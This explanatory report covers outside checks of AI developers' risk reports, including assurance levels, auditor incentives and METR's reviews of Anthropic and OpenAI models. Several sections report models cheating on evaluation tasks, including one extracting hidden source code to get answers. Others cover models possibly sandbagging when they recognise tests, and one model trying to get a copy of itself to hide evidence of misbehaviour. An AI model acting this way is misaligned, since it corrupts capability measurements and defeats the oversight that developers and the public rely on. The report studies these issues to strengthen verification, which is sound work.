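A reviewer can check a developer's report by reading the documents behind it, comparing the reported results with the raw data, running new tests, or inspecting the company. Each method reveals different problems and requires different access.

### What the checker examines

The cheapest kind of check is to read the developer's documents. A reader can find weak arguments and missing tests, but has to assume the figures are right. For example, in October 2026 SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

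Reviewers who see only a model's scores can misjudge its abilities, because checking the raw data can change the figures. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, a monitoring program flagged 27 of 385 attempts at its tasks as possible cheating. METR's staff read the 27 and agreed that 14 were cheating. When those 14 were counted as failures, the estimated length of task the model could complete half the time fell from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

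Drug regulators differ in how much they reanalyze companies' data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally receives individual patient records with a new drug application, and its statisticians rerun the company's main analyses. The European Medicines Agency has traditionally assessed the company's analyses and asked for more when it had doubts. In September 2022, the agency began a pilot in which companies volunteered individual patient records for about ten applications.

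The FDA's extra work seldom leads to a different decision. Kashoki and colleagues (2020) compared 107 applications that went to both agencies between 2014 and 2016 and found that the agencies agreed more than 90% of the time. The reanalysis may still be useful, because a company that expects the FDA to rerun its figures has a reason to get them right before sending them to either agency. Europe may therefore benefit from the American checks.

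Giving reviewers raw data can also lead to disputes that take years to settle. In 2010 an FDA reviewer went through patient records from a large trial of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone and concluded that cases had been mishandled in ways that favoured the drug. The FDA required the manufacturer to commission an independent reassessment from Duke University. Duke's result was close to the trial's original result, and in 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on the drug. Rescoring an AI model's transcripts takes similar judgement, such as deciding what counts as cheating.

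An evaluator that runs its own tests instead of using the developer's scores still relies on the developer to supply the right model. On 11 November 2025, OpenAI told METR that METR had the final version. The next day, OpenAI said that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. If OpenAI hadn't mentioned the bug, METR might have unknowingly published results for a faulty model.

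Inspecting the company can reveal problems that no test of a single model would find. Brundage and colleagues describe how auditors can correctly assess one part of a company but misjudge the company as a whole. An auditor might approve a well-protected public model while staff use a riskier one internally. Or the auditor might approve a product's safeguards when the model's weights are easy to steal, although a thief could run the model without those safeguards. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026).

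### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions, not how safe the company is. An auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of the model, with filters on or off; a few private documents | Three weeks of testing found no sign that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out; gaps between the company's documents and its practice |
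| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, internal safety documents, staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; secret models; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; perhaps several million dollars a year | All models and their weights, training data, any process or decision | The company has carried out no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
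| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; perhaps several million dollars a year | Records that reveal tampering, inspections at short notice, full access for several independent teams | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, if large investments began soon, but called both dates uncertain. Some contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and could gain work from the proposal.

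The move from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the problems in earlier sections. An AAL-1 auditor tests the model but mostly takes the company's word for everything else. An AAL-2 auditor can use the logs to catch a developer that ran a test ten times and reported only the best score. The auditor also checks that the tested model is the one in use, which outsiders couldn't do for any of the nine companies in the *Silent Updates* study.

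Neither level protects much against a company determined to lie. An AAL-2 auditor assumes that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving it. A reviewer with good reason to suspect fraud therefore can't yet buy an audit that would rule it out, and has to rely more on whistleblowers and legal penalties.

### What METR took on trust

METR was unusually open in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about what it didn't verify. On its second day with the model, METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model and the company. OpenAI answered the most important ones five days later. METR published a summary of the answers and said it had assumed they were true.

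| What OpenAI told METR | What METR used it for | What would follow if it were false |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't directly train the model to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning | Treating innocent-looking reasoning as evidence that the model wasn't underperforming on purpose | The reasoning could look innocent whatever the model was doing |
| It had shared any tool or technique known to improve performance drastically | Treating METR's measurement as close to the model's best | The model, and METR's forecast for later ones, could be well above the estimate |
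| The model's abilities were in line with the increase in training | Extending the past trend by six months | The trend would be a poor guide to the next model |
| It didn't rely on the model for critical safety work, or give it security-critical access without human oversight | Concluding that the model had no unusually easy way to sabotage OpenAI's evidence or security | The model might have had such an opportunity, and METR's tests would not have revealed it |

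METR concluded that neither this model nor those OpenAI was likely to build in the next six months posed much risk of taking over AI research or surviving independently on the internet. In its worst-case forecast for April 2026, a model could complete tasks of 13 hours 25 minutes half the time. METR thought that even a model that could do the same with 20-hour tasks would not be capable enough to pose either danger. If OpenAI had withheld a tool that let the model complete tasks 50% longer, the forecast would have been just over 20 hours. The model might still have been safe, but METR would have needed a new argument to show it.

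METR also had its own evidence. When it tried OpenAI's Codex software with the model, performance seemed to get worse. It also gave final and earlier versions of the model two projects that would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, and all ten attempts failed. These results make a large hidden advantage less likely but can't rule one out.

The November report built on METR's assessment of GPT-5 that August, which had also relied partly on what OpenAI said about the model's training, its expected abilities and how to get the best performance from it. A false assurance about GPT-5 could therefore have undermined both reports, even if every answer about the newer model was true.

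An auditor could check some of these statements with AAL-2 access. Training logs would help show whether OpenAI had rewarded the model for hiding its reasoning, and staff could explain which tools they used to get the best results. It would be much harder for the auditor to check that no such tool existed anywhere in the company. Written assurances still have some value, because an employee who signs one has a reason to ask colleagues first, and a written statement is easier to prove false than a vague impression.

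### When the model recognises the test

METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could fairly easily tell when it was working on one of METR's tasks. If a model behaves differently when it is being tested, running the same evaluation again won't show how it behaves otherwise.

METR looked for signs that the model had reasoned about underperforming in 81 transcripts that included its reasoning, and found none. Staff read 30 of the transcripts. For the other 51, they reviewed only what a monitoring program flagged. In an earlier trial, that program had caught 79% of artificial examples. If the model had reasoned about underperforming in 5% of its attempts, METR would have had about a 97% chance of noticing. At 1%, the chance would have been about 50%. Both figures assume that the model wrote down what it was planning, an assumption METR based partly on OpenAI's assurance about training.

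The developer's records become more important as models get better at recognising tests. Training records can show whether the developer accidentally rewarded a model for looking good when observed. Logs of ordinary work inside the company show what the model does when it has little reason to suspect a test. An outside tester can't recreate either kind of record. After reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) recommended investigating more deeply how the model responds to being tested.

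This makes reviewers more dependent on the party they are checking, unless they can inspect the records themselves. A developer's summary of its logs is another disclosure. A reviewer with limited access could at least wait until the developer has recorded the logs, then choose which weeks to see.

### Who chooses and pays the checker

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required heavily polluting factories to hire a private environmental auditor every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 factories.

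The researchers left about half of the factories under the old system. They randomly assigned auditors to the others and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then did back-checks, repeating a random sample of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that they had made them up. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. The factories they audited also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

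A hypothetical AI example shows why the changes could work. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $200,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five more years. An honest but unfavorable report would lose it the client and $1 million in profit. A falsely favorable report has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would cost the evaluator $10 million in other business, or $500,000 on average, so leniency is more profitable. If a central body assigned the work, an honest report would cost the evaluator nothing. If back-checks raised the chance of discovery above 10%, honesty would be more profitable even if the developer still chose the evaluator. Either change is enough in this example, but Gujarat introduced them together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed.

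The results probably transfer only partly to AI. Gujarat had plenty of auditors, a numerical limit and a simple, repeatable measurement. If only three organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks, random assignment will keep sending each of them back to the same developers. Factories also cut pollution because a regulator could punish them, while an honest report on an AI model may not lead to any penalty. Back-checks would transfer best, since a second evaluator can rescore a sample of transcripts without repeating the whole test.

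*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites two American cases which suggest that letting companies choose their reviewer is a bigger problem than having them pay for the review. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if they didn't like the rating, and the agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages. Drug companies have also paid fees that help fund the FDA's reviews since 1992, but they can't take their applications to a more lenient regulator.

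### Evaluators inside the company

AI developers still choose most of their evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic picked the consulting firm Accenture to test its models from inside the company, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The same day, more than 100 researchers said in a public letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with frontier AI companies.

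METR takes no payment from AI companies but has accepted free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The Straits Times reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR therefore avoids one conflict of interest by refusing payment, but still has others to manage.

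METR's terms have improved since it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For that evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR said that OpenAI's review hadn't changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access as its own risk assessors. They still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models.

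NDTV reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have weaker rights. Anthropic has three tiers of access for evaluators, and those in the lowest, including SecureBio, need its approval to publish. If an evaluator in that tier reports no problems, that is therefore weaker evidence that it found none.

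Charnock and colleagues want embedded evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. Evaluators would get whatever information they asked for unless the developer gave a specific reason to refuse. Their reports would state whether any redaction was important to their conclusions. If a serious problem went unresolved, they would take it to the company's board and, if that failed, to the government.

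With permanent access, an evaluator who shares an office with the developer's staff for a year gets to know them and may come to see problems as they do. The Gujarat system avoided this risk. Rotating the individual evaluators would reduce it, but each new one would have to learn the company's systems.

### Proposals for a checking body

By late 2026 several plans competed to put outside checks on a more permanent footing.

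| Design | Who would test | Who would choose the tester | Who would pay | What a bad result could lead to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' voluntary accord | An outside auditor | Not stated | Presumably the company | A report to a committee of the company's board |
| Industry-funded standards body | The body itself | Developers would all use the same body | Developers | Nothing binding at first; later, exclusion from the US market |
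| Statutory regulator | An agency, or private evaluators it authorises | The agency, or an assignment system | Not settled | The government could block the release |
| Federally funded research centres | The centres | The Defense Department | The federal government | Advice to the agencies that decide which models to examine |
| Licensed organisations with a pooled fund | A licensed private organisation | The fund's administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | Action by regulators or courts |

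Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a safety accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. They agreed that companies should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reported. The accord carries no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). A company could comply by hiring a lenient auditor to examine very little, but the accord makes it more awkward for any of the six to have no auditor.

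Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed the standards body. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. Most of its board would be independent technical experts. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, up to 30 days before release, and passing the tests would become compulsory once they had proved reliable. TechCentral reports that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the idea. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected that similar bodies in finance worked because countries faced real penalties for ignoring them.

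Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares frontier models to aircraft in *Policy on the AI Exponential* and proposes compulsory outside testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. TechCentral describes this as a plan for a federal agency, but Amodei would also accept private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects. He and Hassabis therefore disagree less about who runs the tests than about whether a failed test should have legal force from the beginning.

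Anthropic has proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that developers can't shop for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. On 30 November 2026, Amodei also proposed employee-like access for evaluators, and risk assessments before a company trains or internally deploys an advanced model, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported. The assessments would cover companies' internal use of their models, which outside tests before release have mostly missed.

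One weakness of the federal government's classified tests of cyber abilities is that, under the June 2026 executive order, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as outside assessors, which would address this. The centres' contracts restrict other work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, so they would find it harder to contradict the government than to resist a developer.

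Kalkar and colleagues prefer private, specialist verification organisations licensed for particular kinds of work. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and its administrator would assign an evaluator to each job. A developer could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but couldn't choose one. This arrangement is close to the system in Gujarat. A separate body would inspect a sample of the evaluators' work.

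Some American laws include parts of this design. California passed a law in September 2026 that lets organisations apply for official status as verifiers but does not require developers to hire them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to have a licensed organisation assess them every six months. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter Amuse on X, reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer wants a government agency, rather than a licensed organisation, to review the most advanced models.

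### Cost, secrecy, expertise and capture

Audits would be expensive for a small company but not for the largest ones. Anthropic and Accenture's planned $2 billion comes to $400 million a year, which would pay for about 400 AAL-2 audits at the lowest estimated price. The FRONTIER AI Act would limit its most demanding checks to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Waiting for an assessor may be a bigger burden than the fee. Amuse on X warns that if only a few assessors qualify, the queue could keep new companies out of the market. The bill would require Congress's audit office to examine the supply of assessors every year, which would reveal a shortage but not fix it.

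Secrecy is harder to resolve, because the facts a developer most wants to protect can be the ones that matter for risk. Charnock and colleagues argue that working in the developer's offices is safer than working remotely, since the company can control the equipment and what leaves the building. But evaluators on site also come across more secrets by accident. Secrecy also limits what readers see in published reports, such as METR's November report on Anthropic's pace of research. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's many redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster, but accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

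Kalkar and colleagues suggest sending disputes over access to a neutral arbitrator and letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. The second idea is simple and would remove much of the benefit of withholding evidence. If release depended on a positive finding, a developer that refused to show its training records would be no closer to approval than one whose records looked bad.

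Money can't quickly produce more experts. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research had so much material to analyse that they gave much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Training and professional certificates would help in time. Strict independence rules would make the shortage worse at first, because barring anyone who had recently worked for a developer would exclude many of the people who understand its systems.

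The shortage also makes evaluators more vulnerable to capture, in which they come to serve the interests of those they check or those who appoint them. Kalkar and colleagues note that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends, careers and ideas about which risks matter, so they may overlook the same things even when no money changes hands. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that some Trump administration officials worry instead that evaluators are too close to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down.

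A government body could be captured too. In June 2026 the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of Anthropic's models days after launch, and the company had to disable them worldwide for two weeks. Anthropic said the negotiation to restore them followed no rules or protocol. Amodei would limit the power to block a model to four named risks and add protections against political favouritism. Publishing the standard before testing begins would also help, because developers and outsiders could then see whether the reviewer departed from it.

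## What outside checks of AI developers' reports have found

Most of the detailed public checks of AI developers' risk reports come from METR, and most of those concern Anthropic. METR has found few false statements. More often, it agreed with a report's conclusion but thought the evidence was too weak to support it, or found that the public version left out something important. A reviewer can often spot a weak argument by reading the report carefully, but usually needs private records or conversations with staff to find a false statement or an omission.

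### A wrong answer about training

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would commit sabotage, meaning they would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might poison the training data of its successors or plant weaknesses in the company's code. Anthropic concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 often failed at tasks that took more than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

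For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read the unredacted report and a draft critique by an Anthropic team that stress-tests the company's safety arguments. METR also saw sample data from earlier tests and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, much like the one it had sent OpenAI.

In one of its answers, Anthropic wrongly indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure can teach a model to conceal its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR attributed the mistake to miscommunication inside the company.

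A reviewer who accepted the first answer would have trusted the model's reasoning too much. A heavier penalty for lying would probably not have helped, because Anthropic seems to have believed what it said. The follow-up question worked because it led someone at the company to check.

METR had less success in testing the other answers. It wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen what the company had written, but it had completed only one interview by publication, in which it found no substantial inconsistencies. If one in ten knowledgeable employees would have contradicted the company, one interview with a randomly chosen employee would have had a 10% chance of finding the contradiction, and 15 interviews would have had a 79% chance. METR also couldn't verify Anthropic's estimate of how much the computing behind its models had grown, which was part of the argument that Opus 4 wasn't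 a dramatic leap.

METR's other objections were about reasoning. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had improved its report in the meantime. The main remaining disagreement was over whether Opus 4 could pursue a bad goal by something like instinct, without putting it into words. If so, Anthropic's tests might have missed it. METR thought this unlikely and agreed that the risk was low, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities. Someone who read only the public report would have reached the same conclusion but trusted the tests slightly too much.

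This agreement depended on Anthropic's honesty. When METR announced the review, it said that it had assumed good faith on many points and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

### The survey of 16 employees

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and defended the model's safety in a new sabotage report and a broader risk report with a section on automated research. Both reports relied on the same internal survey because the model had become too capable for most of the company's autonomy tests.

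Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. In the sabotage report, Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 believed it could. But in the system card, it wrote that three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five to clarify their answers.

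In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* called the "0 of 16" wording somewhat overstated. While preparing its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, METR learned that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing answer as a no. So fifteen people had put the chance below 50%, and one had given no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

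The survey's design was a bigger problem than the missing answer. The most reassuring option was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought there was a 30% chance, they would all have chosen that option. Anthropic could then have reported the same 0 of 16, even though a 30% chance would not justify calling a risk very low.

METR also thought the survey's wording could have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told employees in the survey that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a risk threshold, and asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. It followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk. METR had no reason to think the company had put strong pressure on them, though it saw only summaries of those conversations. METR also doubted that people can judge AI's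 effect on their own work. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and because the model had been public for months without any credible report of it automating a scientific field. In March, METR had similarly said that several weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident about sabotage risk.

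METR said that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have raised the severity of some of its objections to "critical" if the answers hadn't been good enough. That evidence doesn't exist before release, so a pre-deployment reviewer with the same report would have had to demand more information from Anthropic or run its own tests.

### Private facts that cut both ways

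METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and some of the answers made the model look safer. Anthropic had used an AI system to scan its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power. Anthropic told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, but that people had done a basic check of those and found nothing more worrying in them than in the rest. METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor.

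Another answer revealed an error that had made the model look more dangerous. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at secretly completing a suspicious side task during ordinary work. The company then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about this ability and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had errors nobody had caught.

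METR also noticed that the 2026 report dropped a condition stated in the 2025 report. The earlier report said its conclusion would extend to later models only if no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, since such a company might have weaker safeguards. METR thought Anthropic should restore the condition.

Anthropic and METR disagreed most seriously over whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Anthropic said this was very unlikely. METR said it was "uncertain", because it expected the model to recognise many test scenarios as artificial and knew of bad behaviour that the tests had missed. In its own programming tests, METR had found 19 attempts in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the model's predecessor, though it hadn't checked both models for cheating in exactly the same way. Anthropic monitored only about 10% of its employees' sessions with Claude's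 coding tool, and METR advised raising that share to nearly 100%.

Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's first draft, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The public therefore got a better report than Anthropic's original.

### When the reviewer's own test breaks down

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, mainly to see whether the model could automate AI research. METR used its standard measure, the length of software task that a model can complete half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the task length Sol could handle depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

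| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tests can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success treats finding a bug in the test as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

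Cheating had been a much smaller problem seven months earlier. Counting it as success instead of failure raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a factor of about 1.4, compared with at least 24 for Sol.

METR then fell back on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had given it and on the long-term trend in AI progress to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, couldn't fully automate AI research, and didn't reach the "critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Those conclusions may well be right, but METR relied on the developer's numbers to judge how capable the model was, and an independent test is supposed to make that unnecessary.

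OpenAI also told METR about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because a company that catches and reports this would probably catch worse behaviour. METR also said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Both judgements are reasonable, but together they mean that a reviewer could learn very little from a report of few incidents.

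OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account before publication. OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, as it could with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but METR said OpenAI's review hadn't changed METR's conclusions.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In its May review, METR objected that AI could greatly speed up AI research long before it automated the work completely. By August, Anthropic was reporting on such speedups. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. By that point, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its internal AI development much more closely.

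The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less certain in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and although Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, it wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

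The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. If the error followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3, for example, an estimate of 1.97 would leave a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would lower that chance, but it would still be higher than most readers would infer from "not yet".

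METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to KSL, METR also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

Anthropic's public statement accurately gave its best guess but left out how close that guess was to the threshold and how unsure the company was. A reader would have understood the danger of a catastrophe correctly but been mistaken about whether the company's promised protections were due.

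The report was also going out of date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training one new internal model in August or September and another in September or October. A report about July couldn't have covered either model, and both existed by the time METR's review came out on 5 November. Anthropic had also changed its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report, so anyone comparing the two reports has to check which threshold each one used.

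METR also reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models, but with much less access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. Anthropic's report also includes a review by Claude of the misalignment assessment, but this can hardly count as an outside check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

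### Eleven weeks with Anthropic's data

The review of the August report's research section came out of a much larger investigation. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing, staff surveys, forecasts for a future model, and about 15 interviews with key employees. According to the blog thezvi, METR wrote a full report of about 100 pages. The public version is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

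Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence came from an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining on this index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

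The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. Under other assumptions about how test difficulty varies, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look bigger than it was.

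From the public models alone, a reader could argue that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic built its Mythos model, and had otherwise continued at the old pace, as the blog thezvi points out. The newer internal models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. According to the same blog, METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Even these specialists, who had followed the company for years, would have misjudged its pace from public information.

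The investigation also shows how unreliable staff estimates can be. In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence because it estimated that the company was progressing only about twice as fast as before. The two figures could differ because an employee may set up ten experiments in an afternoon and still wait weeks for a training run.

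METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the speed-up. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October, but this was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the figure. METR found no bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident about this either, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. A shorter review with less data might have reported one of those earlier views.

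Even this investigation relied heavily on Anthropic. METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it couldn't rerun the tests, and any systematic mistake in the company's scoring would have carried over into METR's estimate. Anthropic also withheld a few pieces of information it considered too sensitive. The company had mixed incentives, because a faster pace brought costly safety commitments closer but could also appeal to investors when it was about to sell shares to the public.

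### What the redactions leave to trust

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the November report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a tradeoff that Anthropic was still weighing.

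Safety and competitive position are both plausible reasons for the redactions. Either would lead a company to remove much the same text, so outsiders can't judge the motive from what is missing. Neither reason would prevent Anthropic from showing the full report to a government that could keep it secret. The blog thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena it.

METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But METR noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information and, according to Brinsa, acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Most readers therefore had to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is an improvement, since METR has less to gain from a favourable result,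 but these readers still can't check the reasoning.

Redactions had mattered much less in earlier reviews. In 2025 METR compared the full and public versions of the pilot report and found the cuts small, clearly marked and justified on balance. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added some information about two of the cuts. The Opus 4.6 sabotage report had five redactions, and METR thought only one contained anything the company could have published with little downside. The November investigation went much deeper into how Anthropic builds its models, so there was more to redact. A developer that gives an evaluator more access may therefore publish a smaller share of what the evaluator saw.

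Anthropic's control over METR's conclusions has shrunk. Anthropic could have vetoed the March and May reviews, but in November it could only redact non-public information.

In METR's spring 2026 exercise with four companies, the participants had some supporting details removed. METR did not flag every removal because it made what it called a subjective judgement that some of the details had little bearing on its conclusions.

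### Government tests and broken promises

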